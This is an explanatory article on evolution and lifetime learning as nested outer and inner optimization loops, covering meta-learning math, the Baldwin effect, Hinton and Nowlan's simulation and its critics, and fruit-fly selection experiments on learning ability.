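# Evolution and lifetime learning as outer and inner optimization loops

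## What are the outer and inner loops?

Natural selection shapes animal behaviour over many generations by changing the genes that build the nervous system, while experience shapes it within a single life by changing the nervous system itself. Learning doesn't change the genes an animal passes on, so its offspring start again from what they inherit. Machine learning researchers describe these two processes as nested optimization loops. An optimization loop is any procedure that makes a small change, checks a score and repeats. Evolution is the outer loop, a slow search over ways of building a learner. Lifetime learning is the inner loop, which runs from birth to death for every individual that the outer loop produces.

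Computer scientists have copied this arrangement for decades, partly because it has already worked once. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls Darwinian evolution "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm", yet it went from the simplest replicators to the human mind. Clune adds that this took unfathomable amounts of computation. Anyone who hopes to repeat the result with less computation has to know which part of a machine corresponds to which part of an animal.

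### Vocabulary

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, a molecule that stores information in a sequence built from four chemical letters. A gene is a stretch of that sequence from which cells make a product, usually a protein. An allele is one of the versions of a gene found in a population. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genome. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes how cells of many different types arise from it by switching groups of genes on and off. The genome therefore works more like a set of conditional instructions than a drawing of the finished animal.

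Neurons, or brain cells, meet at synapses, where the activity of one neuron raises or lowers the activity of another. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of these synapses. Fitness is the expected number of offspring of an individual with a given genome. Alleles that raise fitness become more common from one generation to the next, and mutations, random changes in DNA, supply new alleles.

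A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust the parameters. It computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases the error fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. The learning rate scales this step. An evolutionary algorithm instead makes many randomly altered copies of a candidate, scores each copy, and builds the next generation from those that scored well, without using a gradient. Both the inner and the outer loop can use either method.

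### The formal statement

Let θ stand for everything that learning changes, such as synapse strengths or a network's weights. Let φ stand for everything that is already settled when learning begins, such as a genome or a learning rule. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, use φ in this way for an artificial agent's counterpart of a genetic code. At "birth" φ sets the agent's starting state and a fixed controller that directs its learning. The agent then learns from its environment, and a fitness function scores the whole life at its end. In a simplified form that covers both animals and machines:

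$$\theta_0 = \text{Init}(\varphi), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \text{Update}_\varphi(\theta_k, e_k)$$

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i\big(\theta_K^{(i)}\big)$$

The first line is the inner loop. The learner starts at θ₀, and each piece of experience *e* changes θ a little, by a rule that φ determines. The second line is the outer loop. *L* measures the learner's error on task *i* after *K* steps of learning on that task, and the outer loop looks for the φ with the lowest average error over all *N* tasks. For an animal, high fitness takes the place of low error. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as working through the examples of one task and the outer loop as working through the set of tasks.

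The outer variable φ can represent very different things. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (2021) allows it to be anything that affects inner-loop training, including the starting weights and the learning function itself. It can also be a set of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that an engineer fixes before training starts. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, treat tuning hyperparameters and training a system to learn as one mathematical problem, and interpret the outer variable differently in each case.

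The problem is hard because the outer score depends on φ only through the result of learning. *A Bridge Between Hyperparameter Optimization and Learning-to-learn* (2017) notes that this result generally has no formula that can be evaluated directly. Judging a φ therefore requires running the inner loop, or at least an approximation of it. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that a whole life cycle is a single data point for the outer loop, so improving φ may take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own. Many researchers avoid this much computation by choosing tasks that a learner can finish after a handful of examples.

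An outer loop is useful because learners have little time. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares evolution to the outer loop and learning to the inner one, and argues that tuning a learner in advance makes sense only if the data in the inner loop is limited. An animal that must recognise predators in its first season can't make up for a poor start the way a learner with endless experience often could.

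There is some room for doubt about calling evolution an optimizer, since nobody set it a goal. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, gives a derivation that makes the description exact for a simplified organism. If φ is a list of continuous numbers, reproduction is asexual and the population is tightly clustered, then the average genome φ moves from generation *g* to the next according to

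$$\varphi_{g+1} = \varphi_g + \sigma_g^2 \,\nabla \log F(\varphi_g) + \text{noise},$$

where *F* is fitness and σ² is the genetic variance of the population. This is gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, and the variance plays the part of the learning rate: a population with more variety moves faster. Real genomes consist of discrete letters, and most animals mix the genes of two parents, so the equation is an idealisation. Nor does it make intelligence the target. The hill that a population climbs is reproductive success, it changes shape every generation, and Dupoux and colleagues point out that brainless organisms still make up most of the living mass on Earth.

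### A worked example

The smallest useful case has one number to learn. Let θ be a single parameter, and let the error on a task be ½*a*θ², where *a* differs from task to task and sets how sharply the error rises as θ moves away from 0. The learner starts at θ = 1 and takes one step of gradient descent. The gradient of the error is *a*θ, which equals *a* at the start, so a step with learning rate η takes the learner to

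$$\theta_1 = 1 - \eta a, \qquad \text{with error } \tfrac{1}{2}a(1-\eta a)^2.$$

Here φ is just η, a genome with one number in it.

Suppose the outer loop has two tasks, *a* = 1 and *a* = 4. They call for different learning rates: η = 1 would solve the shallow task in one step, and η = ¼ would solve the steep one. The average error after the step is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-\eta)^2 + (1-4\eta)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives η = 17/65, about 0.26. With that rate the average error falls from 1.25 to about 0.14. The steep task gets most of the benefit, with its error dropping from 2 to 0.004, while the error on the shallow task drops only from 0.5 to 0.27. The steep task had more error to lose, and it dominates the compromise.

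An evolutionary algorithm would find the same answer without calculus. The candidates 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 have average errors of 0.20, 0.16 and 1.06, so the algorithm keeps 0.3, tries values near it, and closes in on 0.26. Testing each candidate requires one complete inner loop on each task, which takes little computation here but an enormous amount when the inner loop is a lifetime.

On a task with *a* = 10, the same step takes the learner from θ = 1 to θ ≈ −1.62, past the target. The error rises from 5 to about 13. Each step multiplies the error by about 2.6, so after ten steps it is more than 14,000 times its starting value. The error also grows with every step on any other task with *a* above about 7.6. The outer loop has found a rule that is good only for its own tasks, and its score on those tasks did not show this.

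Adding the new task to the outer loop's collection repairs the rule. The best η for all three tasks is about 0.11, which reduces the error on each of them. But learning is slower on *a* = 4, where the error now drops from 2 to 0.63 instead of to 0.004. The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, covers the extreme case of all possible tasks. In Grimmer's summary, no learner can outperform another on average across them. An outer loop benefits only from what its tasks have in common, and a learning mechanism that evolution produced is general only relative to the kinds of problems that ancestors survived.

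### A complete system in miniature

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a system with a counterpart for every biological part. The learner is a network of 70 artificial neurons, whose "genome" holds two numbers for every connection: an innate weight, and a plasticity coefficient that sets how much experience can alter the connection. In each lifetime the network faces 400 trials of a single task. In each trial it receives two yes-or-no signals in succession, gives an answer, and gets a reward signal that changes its connections. These changes reset to zero at every birth, so descendants don't inherit what a network learns. The outer loop creates 500 mutated individuals per generation, scores each by its errors over the last 100 trials, and shifts the genome accordingly, for 1,000 generations or half a million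 lifetimes in total.

Miconi kept one task out of evolution, which was to report whether the two signals were the same. Networks with the evolved genome learned it within one lifetime, whereas networks from generation 0 hardly improved in 400 trials. This is evidence that an outer loop can find a way of learning as well as a set of answers, but it shows only modest generalization, because the new task came from the same family of 16 as the 14 training tasks.

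The experiment also shows that "inner" and "outer" are relative terms. Within a single trial, the network remembers the first signal until the second arrives through its temporary activity, without changing any connection. Miconi counts this as a third loop inside the other two. In most machine-learning experiments of this kind, researchers would call the 400 trials the outer loop and the single trial the inner one.

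### Sizes

In animals, the inner loop has far more to set than the outer loop. Evolution, the outer loop, sets the genome, which in humans has about three billion letters, according to the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on everlasting memory crystal* (2024). Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, or 750 megabytes. Lifetime learning, the inner loop, sets the strengths of the brain's synapses. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) puts their number between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ and warns that this number is much less certain than the count of neurons, which is about 10¹¹.

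At one byte per synapse, a record of one brain would fill between 130,000 and 1.3 million genomes. One byte is an underestimate, since identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections, but it can contain rules for growing them and rules for changing them. The byte count doesn't settle how much of the adult brain comes from each kind of rule, since a short rule can generate a large, regular pattern without any learning. The genome's 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes are also an upper limit on the information it holds about the brain. Cotra notes that only some fraction of the genome concerns the brain, and that mice have essentially as many letters as people.

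The inner loop runs for about 10⁹ seconds, Cotra's round figure for the roughly 32 years between infancy and a person's most productive age. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain has 100,000 synapses for every second of experience.

In biology, a small genome produces a large brain, but in Miconi's network the inherited part is larger than the part learned during a lifetime. The genome holds two numbers per connection, while learning adjusts only one number per connection. An engineer can therefore copy biology's two nested loops without also copying its small genome.

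The main question in comparing large AI models with evolution and lifetime learning is which part of the AI system corresponds to the genome. Gradient descent sets a model's weights during one long training run, using a learning rule that people wrote by hand. On one reading, that run is a lifetime, the weights are synapses, and the genome is the architecture together with the learning rule. The outer loop is then mostly human, and Dupoux and colleagues locate it in ordinary scientific work, including research teams, publications and shared code. On another reading, the training run is evolution, the weights are the genome, and lifetime learning is whatever the model picks up in its temporary activity as it runs, much as Miconi's network holds on to the first signal. Cotra's genome anchor, which gives a model about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, draws on this second reading.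 The choice affects estimates of the computation needed to train an AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. In a summary of Cotra's framework by the research group Epoch AI, the median estimate is about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations if based on a human lifetime and about 10³³ if based on the genome.

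## How can learning speed up evolution if nothing learned is inherited?

Offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, but learning can change which genes spread, and under some conditions it greatly shortens evolution's search.

### Baldwin's proposal

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during life, so an animal that stretches its neck to reach high leaves would have offspring with slightly longer necks. By the 1890s the German biologist August Weismann had persuaded most Darwinians that heredity doesn't work this way. As the philosopher David Papineau summarizes it, acquiring a trait can't in itself alter the genetic material of a lineage.

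The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a Darwinian explanation in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896). Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn published much the same idea that year. In Baldwin's example, the human grip, creatures hold objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side until a few discover, under pressure, how to press the thumb against the fingers. If the new grip is so useful that the young who can't manage it die, the survivors are those whose inborn makeup allows them to learn it, and their offspring tend to share that makeup. Each generation learns the grip afresh, which keeps the species alive while inborn variations that make the grip easier accumulate. Eventually it may become an instinct.

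Learning changes which genes natural selection favours, so a learned trait can later become innate even though no one inherits the learning itself. This is called the Baldwin effect. First the ability to learn the trait spreads, and then an inborn version replaces the learned one. In a review of *A New Factor in Evolution*, the psychologist James Cattell objected that if the ability to learn is itself an inborn variation, the theory reduces to chance variation and natural selection. That is true, and it is why the effect does not require Lamarckian inheritance. Baldwin even argued that Lamarckian inheritance would be a handicap, because it would fix so much of a child's nervous system in advance that little capacity to learn would remain.

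In evolutionary algorithms, programmers often take the Lamarckian shortcut of writing the learned result back into the genome. According to *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026), most "memetic" algorithms, which improve every candidate by local search before selection, work this way. The shortcut is easy when the genome and the finished solution are the same string of symbols. It is much harder when a genome has to go through development and learning first, because the programmer must then work out which genes would have produced the learned result. For a brain, the genome is also too small to hold most of what the synapses store.

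### Genetic assimilation

Many authors treat "Baldwin effect" and "genetic assimilation" as synonyms, but genetic assimilation need not involve learning. It occurs when a trait that at first appears only under particular environmental conditions comes to appear without them after generations of selection. The term comes from the British biologist Conrad Waddington, whose own evidence came from fruit flies. Lancaster University's *Genetic assimilation* dates the term to 1953.

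Crispo (2007), in *The Baldwin Effect and Genetic Assimilation*, distinguishes the two mechanisms by how each relates to genetic accommodation, which is heritable change that follows a newly induced trait. Genetic assimilation is one type of accommodation. The Baldwin effect includes accommodation but begins earlier, when individuals that can adjust survive.

Baldwin may not have thought that a learned trait had to become innate. In *Organic Selection and Social Heredity*, Le points to Baldwin's interest in imitation and teaching, which pass skills between generations without genes. Where the young learn reliably from their elders, selection could favour a greater capacity to learn over fixed instincts. On Le's account, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who named the Baldwin effect in 1953, added the requirement that an inborn trait replace the learned one, and later computer models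 adopted this version.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Baldwin did not estimate the size of the effect. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, did so for a deliberately extreme case. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one pattern of connections is useful. Every other pattern is equally useless, even if it is wrong in only one place, so a failed attempt provides no information about how close it was to the right pattern.

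One gene controls each connection, and it has three possible alleles. A 1 fixes the connection in the right state, and a 0 fixes it in the wrong state. A "?" leaves it open for the organism to set during its life. The population has 1,000 organisms, and on average 25% of their alleles are right, 25% are wrong and 50% are open.

Each organism then gets up to 1,000 learning trials. On each trial it sets all its open switches at random, and if the complete pattern is right it recognises this and stops. The crudeness is deliberate, since any sensible learning method would do better than blind guessing. An organism that succeeds on trial *g* has fitness

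$$w = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - g)}{1000}.$$

An organism that never succeeds has fitness 1, one that succeeds on trial 500 has fitness 10.5, and one born with all 20 connections right has fitness 20. An organism's chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to its fitness. A child takes its genes from one parent up to a random cut point and from the other after it. It inherits question marks as question marks, whatever switch settings its parents found.

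Without learning, a random genome of twenty 0s and 1s has a 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of being correct. A population of 1,000 would take about a thousand generations to produce one correct genome.

With learning, an organism can find the pattern as long as none of its genes are wrong. The chance that all 20 are either right or open is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.0032. On average, two-thirds of the genes in these organisms are open, which leaves about 13 switches to guess. A single guess sets 13 switches correctly one time in 8,192, so 1,000 guesses succeed about 11% of the time. Some of these organisms have fewer open genes and succeed much more often, which raises the group's average to about 18%. Roughly one organism in 1,800 therefore finds the pattern in the first generation, compared with one in a million without learning.

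Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gave a higher figure of about two winners per 1,000 and reported simulations that agreed. But the formula assumes ten open genes per candidate, which is the average for the whole population. Organisms without a wrong gene have more on average.

Learning also creates a slope. The fitness formula gives these averages for genomes in which every gene that isn't open is right:

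| Open genes | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 20 |
| 6 | nearly certain | 18.8 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

Without learning, a genome with 19 right genes has fitness 1, the same as a genome with none. With learning, replacing an open gene with a right one always raises the fitness of a genome that has no wrong genes, and going from 13 open genes to 10 nearly quadruples it. Learning therefore surrounds the single fitness spike with a slope that selection can climb. Genomes with even one wrong gene still have fitness 1, so the wrong alleles are the first to disappear.

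Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. According to *How to Shift Bias* by the computer scientist Peter Turney, average fitness with learning reached about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with an expected value of about 1 without it. Those 50 generations contain 50,000 organisms, about 5% of the number of possible patterns, but the organisms make up to 50 million guesses, nearly 50 times the number of patterns. Learning therefore reduced the number of organisms needed, though the total number of attempts was large. This matters because a guess (an inner-loop step) takes an animal far less effort than producing and raising another animal (an outer-loop step).

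### How the population changes

Belew found that allele frequencies hardly change for several generations, even though a few organisms succeed. A successful organism nearly always mates with one that carries wrong alleles, so most of its offspring carry them too. But successful organisms have many offspring, so right and open alleles slowly become more common. Eventually two successful organisms mate and produce offspring without wrong alleles, and within a few generations such organisms take over. When this mating happens depends on luck and varies a good deal from run to run.

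Selection then starts to replace open genes with right ones, but it never finishes. In Belew's runs, about 30% of the genes were still open after 500 generations. Hinton and Nowlan had seen the same effect and attributed it to weak selection, since an organism with only a few open genes learns the right settings almost immediately. Belew calculated that an organism with five open genes has an advantage of about 3% when everyone else has six.

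A small steady advantage should still win in the long run, and Belew expected the open alleles to vanish very slowly. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, attributed their survival to genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies that occurs in any finite population. When selection is this weak, an open allele can reach 100% frequency by chance at one of the 20 positions. The simulation has no mutation, so the correct allele can never return there.

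### Did the simulation show the Baldwin effect?

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the 1987 graph does not demonstrate the whole Baldwin effect. It shows open alleles persisting while wrong ones disappear, which means that selection favours the ability to learn. This is only the first step of Baldwin's proposal. In the second step, the open alleles also disappear and every organism is born with the right pattern.

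To find out how often that happens, Fontanari and Santos repeated the simulation between 100,000 and 100 million times for each setting, running each one until its outcome was certain. With the original parameters, the fully innate pattern took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. In the other runs that pattern became impossible, and in one of them an open allele had taken over a position by generation 91. Without learning, they estimated the probability of success at about 9 × 10⁻⁸, extrapolating from easier cases because success is too rare to count. On these figures, learning improves the odds by six orders of magnitude.

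The size of that improvement depends on which population without learning is used for comparison. The one above starts with only 25% right alleles, so in effect every open gene has become a wrong one. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) instead starts with half the alleles right and half wrong, as if a coin toss had settled each open gene. Organisms that couldn't learn then reached the fully innate pattern in 17.2% of runs, after 174 generations on average. With a population of about 10,000, success was almost guaranteed.

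Compared with this second baseline, learning doesn't raise the chance of ending up with a fully innate pattern, and it makes the process nearly twelve times slower. But it does provide the useful behaviour in the meantime. Organisms that can find the pattern dominate a typical learning population within a few dozen generations, whereas most populations without learning never acquire it.

The starting allele frequencies also determine whether a correct genome can spread without learning. Hinton and Nowlan argued that such a genome would be lost even if it appeared, because mating would break it up and leave it with fewer than one correct child on average. A correct parent has a correct child only if the genes from its partner are also right. Santos and colleagues calculated that, when half of all alleles are right, this happens in about one mating in 19. A genome with fitness 20 takes part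 in about 40 matings per generation, so it leaves about two correct children, and its numbers double. When only a quarter of the alleles are right, it happens in one mating in 57, which leaves about 0.7 correct children. Hinton and Nowlan's claim therefore holds at the frequencies they used, but not for evolution without learning in general.

### Cooperation in place of learning

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) removes learning from the model. Each of the 1,024 agents has 20 genes. The only alleles are 1 and 0, and 30% start as 1. At each of 20 time steps, the agents form random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1, and agents in groups that succeed early have more offspring.

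The chance that a single agent starts with all 20 genes right is about 3 in 100 billion. Four agents are much more likely to cover all 20 genes between them, and about one of the 256 groups does so at the first step, which is enough to start selection. The average number of right genes rises quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20, whereas without cooperation the population makes no progress. The slowdown has the same cause as the persistent question marks. Once agents have 16 right genes on average, 97% of groups succeed, so an agent gains little from having the last four. When Houghton gave extra offspring to agents that could succeed alone, the average rose quickly to 20.

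This result changes the explanation of Hinton and Nowlan's. Learning matters in their model because it gives an incomplete set of genes some value, and other processes can do the same. Houghton's version applies more narrowly, since it needs a trait that group members can divide among themselves. A follow-up, *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025), supports the idea in a richer simulation built on cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple local rules.

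### The costs of learning

In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney complains that computer scientists had noticed how learning helps evolution but mostly ignored its drawbacks. Turney lists ten trade-offs between learning and instinct. Learning has the advantage when the environment changes quickly, when behaviour has to adapt to varied conditions, when fitness has sharp peaks that need smoothing, when inherited assumptions are likely to be wrong, and when the environment gives detailed feedback about mistakes. Instinct is more reliable, because a learner may never have the right experience. It also uses less energy and avoids the dangerous period before an animal masters a skill. Evolution searches widely, while a learner explores near its starting point. Finally, an animal learns to reach immediate goals, such as eating sweet food, that may not match reproductive success.

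Hinton and Nowlan's formula includes only one of these disadvantages of learning, the time spent guessing, but the second step of the Baldwin effect depends on it. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, argues that traits become innate because learning them has disadvantages. If it had none, an organism that learned the pattern would be as fit as one born with it, and selection would not favor the innate pattern.

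Fontanari and Santos found this pattern in their results. As the limit on trials rises, learning reduces fitness less, and the top of the hill flattens. For 20 genes, the limit most likely to produce a fully innate pattern is about 256 trials, well below the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan allowed. When they let the limit evolve, selection favoured organisms with higher limits, even though higher limits make full assimilation less likely.

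Belew made learning easier in another way, by letting successful parents pass on a hint that raised their children's chance of guessing each open switch correctly from 50% to 60%. The population found the answer sooner but settled at about 80% open alleles and 20% right ones, roughly the reverse of the original proportions. This fits Le's reading of Baldwin, that good teaching reduces the pressure to turn a skill into an instinct.

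Selection usually works against learning in a stable environment. In the minimal model of *The forces at hand* (2026), plasticity, an individual's capacity to adjust during life, is beneficial only because the environment changes. If nothing changes, selection always works against it. Hinton and Nowlan's environment never changes, but their organisms start without the answer, much like a population whose surroundings have just changed. Learning helps most at the start, and its benefit shrinks as the genes encode more of the answer.

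### What survives the criticism

The central argument is sound. When a trait helps only if it is complete, selection can't favor a partial set of the genes for it. If an organism can learn the missing parts during its life, a partial set becomes useful, and selection can favor it without any information passing from the brain to the genome. The critics accept this, and by Fontanari and Santos's measure the gain from learning can be enormous when the right alleles are rare.

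It is much less certain how often nature meets these conditions. Hinton and Nowlan wrote that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise lack a good path. Fontanari and Santos doubt that traits with no useful intermediate stage exist, since complex organs normally evolve from simpler ones that already had a function. Learners also need more trials as the problem grows. With 30 genes instead of 20, and half of them open, a learner faces 32,768 combinations, and Santos and colleagues calculate that a limit of 1,000 trials would delay the solution by more than 1,000 generations. Learners that use feedback would need fewer attempts than blind guessers, so the delay would probably be shorter for real animals.

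Mayley points out that a learned trait can become innate by small steps only if a small change in behaviour corresponds to a small change in the genome. Hinton and Nowlan built this in by giving each connection its own gene, so replacing a single "?" with a 1 makes one learned setting permanent. Mayley also constructed a code in which altering one of 20 elements of behaviour requires changing 19 genes. With that code, learning can reward a genome far from the one that would produce the same behaviour from birth. Real genomes lie somewhere between these cases because one gene must influence many connections, which most simulations leave out. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most computational studies of the effect still use simple strings of bits in environments that change slowly or not at all.

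Evidence from living populations is also thin. More than a century after Baldwin's paper, Santos and colleagues found no clear case in nature. A clear case requires evidence that plasticity helped a population survive and that the trait later became more innate. They describe a group of dark-eyed juncos that came close. The birds settled in coastal California and bred at a different season, but there was evidence only that plasticity helped them survive.

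## When does evolution favour learning over instinct?

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation the environment never changed, and selection slowly replaced learning with inborn settings. Real animals keep learning because the conditions they meet often differ from those that shaped their genes. Instinct can handle some of this variation. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, describes birds in temperate regions that start courting as the days lengthen and migrate as the days shorten. Genes can encode a conditional rule like this if the cue has had the same meaning for many generations. Learning depends on an individual's memory of its own experience, so it also works for cues that no ancestor met, such as the lever a captive bird presses for food.

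### A simple model

Suppose an animal spends its life choosing between two foods, only one of which is nutritious. An instinctive animal always eats the food its genes prefer. A learner first samples both at random and then sticks with the better one. Four numbers decide which animal eats better:

- *p* is the chance that the inherited preference is right.
- *q* is the chance that a learned preference is right when the animal acts on it.
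- *s* is the fraction of life spent sampling, during which the learner is right half the time.
- *k* is the upkeep of the learner's brain, as a fraction of the food that a perfect chooser would collect.

Learning pays when

$$(1-s)\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}s - k > p.$$

Change between generations lowers *p*. If the nutritious food switches with probability *u* in each generation, and the population's genes lag *n* generations behind, then

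$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-2u)^n\right].$$

Change within a lifetime lowers *q*, because lessons go out of date.

With *s* = 0.1, *k* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.95, the left side of the inequality is 0.855. If the genes lag by one generation, learning beats instinct when the food switches more often than about once in seven generations. If they lag by five, a switch every 30 generations is enough. But if the food changes so fast that *q* falls to 0.5, the left side becomes 0.5 − *k*, which is worse than choosing at random with no upkeep. Evolution therefore favours learning when the environment changes too fast for genes to follow but slowly enough that a lesson stays useful for most of a life.

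The upkeep can take a lot of energy. Kawecki notes that the human brain makes up about 2% of adult body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and as much as 50% in infants. The model also treats a wrong choice as a missed meal, but some mistakes are fatal. Turney gives avoiding snakes as an example of something better known from birth.

### Breeding flies to learn

Mery and Kawecki created conditions that favour learning in a laboratory population of fruit flies. In each generation they offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice, and one of the two contained bitter quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later they gave the flies fresh orange and pineapple without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations,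 so an inherited preference for either fruit would have helped only in every other generation. Within a generation the correct fruit stayed the same, so flies could use what they had learned.

The original population showed no detectable learning in this test, and neither did the unselected controls. Within about two dozen generations, all the selected populations showed learning. The controls could also learn, reaching similar scores with enough training, but the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. The selected flies' preference was still detectable after three hours, whereas the controls had lost most of theirs after one.

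In a second test, the flies smelled two odours in turn, one of them accompanied by violent shaking, and then chose between the odours in a T-shaped maze. The selected flies did substantially better than the controls, and after repeated spaced training they also remembered the lesson better a day later. This test involved a different behaviour and a different kind of unpleasant experience from the fruit test, so selection seems to have acted on a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences.

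The populations that evolved better learning were worse at competing as larvae. Kawecki's group raised larvae from each population alongside a standard competitor strain, with too little food for all of them. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their trials, and selected flies about 55% in theirs. This loss occurred before the flies could learn anything about egg-laying, so it belongs in *k*, the fitness lost by having the ability to learn, and not in *s*, the fitness lost by using it. Crosses between the selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause. Selected females also lived 15% shorter lives than the controls, and selected males 10% shorter, although flies in nature rarely live long enough for this to matter.

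Selection in the opposite direction gave matching results. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that flies from long-lived populations learned almost 40% less well early in life, and Kawecki reports that flies adapted to very poor food also learned worse. If better learning reduces a larva's chances when food is short, that could explain why wild flies haven't evolved to learn better, even though they have the genetic potential to do so.

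The drawbacks of better learning vary between species. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes a similar experiment on a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in the pupae of other insects. Each new generation came only from females that returned to the colour on which they had found hosts a day earlier. All four selected lines improved within ten generations. According to *What are the costs of learning?*, the fast-learning wasps showed only modest trade-offs, and their brains were no larger than those of the controls.

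Selection also doesn't always produce better learners. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that selection on fruit flies changed their climbing but not their learning, and Kawecki mentions another failed attempt that used odours and shaking.

### Turning a learned or induced trait into an innate one

Mery and Kawecki also tested whether learning speeds up the evolution of an instinct. This time they rewarded the same fruit in every generation. Some populations had to rely on their inborn preference, while others first had a chance to learn that the wrong fruit was bitter. Learning slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but sped up the evolution of one for pineapple.

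Kawecki's explanation starts from the flies' original preferences, which averaged 57% for orange and 40% for pineapple. Experience probably changes behaviour most in a fly with no strong preference, because a fly that strongly dislikes the good fruit rarely samples it, and a fly that already prefers it has little left to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning raises one fly's preference for the good fruit from an inborn 35% to 40%, and another's from 45% to 60%. The second fly then lays 1.5 times as many eggs on the good fruit as the first, instead of 1.3 times, so selection on the inborn preference is stronger. If learning instead raises preferences of 55% and 65% to 75% and 80%, the ratio falls from 1.18 to 1.07 and selection is weaker.

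This fits a general condition that Kawecki takes from theoretical work by Paenke and colleagues. Learning speeds up the response to selection if it raises fitness proportionally more in individuals whose genes already suit the environment better. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms met this condition because those with more correct genes were much more likely to find the rest by guessing. Kawecki calls the fly experiment the first direct demonstration of the Baldwin effect, but presents the explanation as a hypothesis that another could replace.

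Waddington's earlier experiments concerned a kind of plasticity that involves no learning. Some fruit flies that experience a heat shock as pupae grow wings without a vein called the crossvein. Waddington bred from those flies and repeated the heat shock for many generations, until some flies lacked the vein without any heat shock. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity in nematode feeding structures* reports that about 20 generations of selection produced a similar result with ether vapour, which alters the body plan of some flies.

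Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, repeated the procedure with another heat-induced trait, extra wing veins. In a population made by crossing four inbred lines, the veins appeared without heat shock from the eighth generation, and after further selection every fly eventually had them. When the four lines were kept separate, the trait became innate in only one. It never did in another, and the other two died out after three generations of heat shock.

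Sabarís and colleagues also evolved flies with extra veins by selecting for the trait without any heat shock. Selection had mostly worked on variants already in the starting population, so heat was useful for exposing them but not necessary. Because the experimenters chose which flies bred, the trait didn't have to be useful to the flies. These experiments show that an induced trait can become innate, but not how often natural selection would favour that change.

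### Simulations with many possible lives

A single inborn behaviour can't succeed if each life presents a different task. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) used this fact in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* to evolve neural networks that learn quickly. The genome held a network's starting weights and, in some experiments, settings such as its learning rate. Every network learned by gradient descent, and its offspring inherited its starting weights but not what it had learned.

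In the first task, a network had to reproduce one sine wave in each life, with a random height and position, from 10 points and five learning steps. A network that couldn't learn could do no better than output the average of all the waves. The evolved networks produced a sine wave at birth and moved it to the right place within the five steps. They did about as well as a network trained by gradient-based meta-learning, in which the outer loop also follows gradients.

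In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in some 30-second episodes and backwards in others. Fernando and colleagues compared three kinds of evolution. Baldwinian cheetahs, which started each episode from their inherited weights, did best, followed by cheetahs that couldn't learn. Lamarckian cheetahs, which kept and passed on whatever they had learned, did worst because they got stuck running backwards. Lamarckian inheritance did best in a different task, where the target speed rose slightly in each episode, because the weights from one episode were then a good start for the next.

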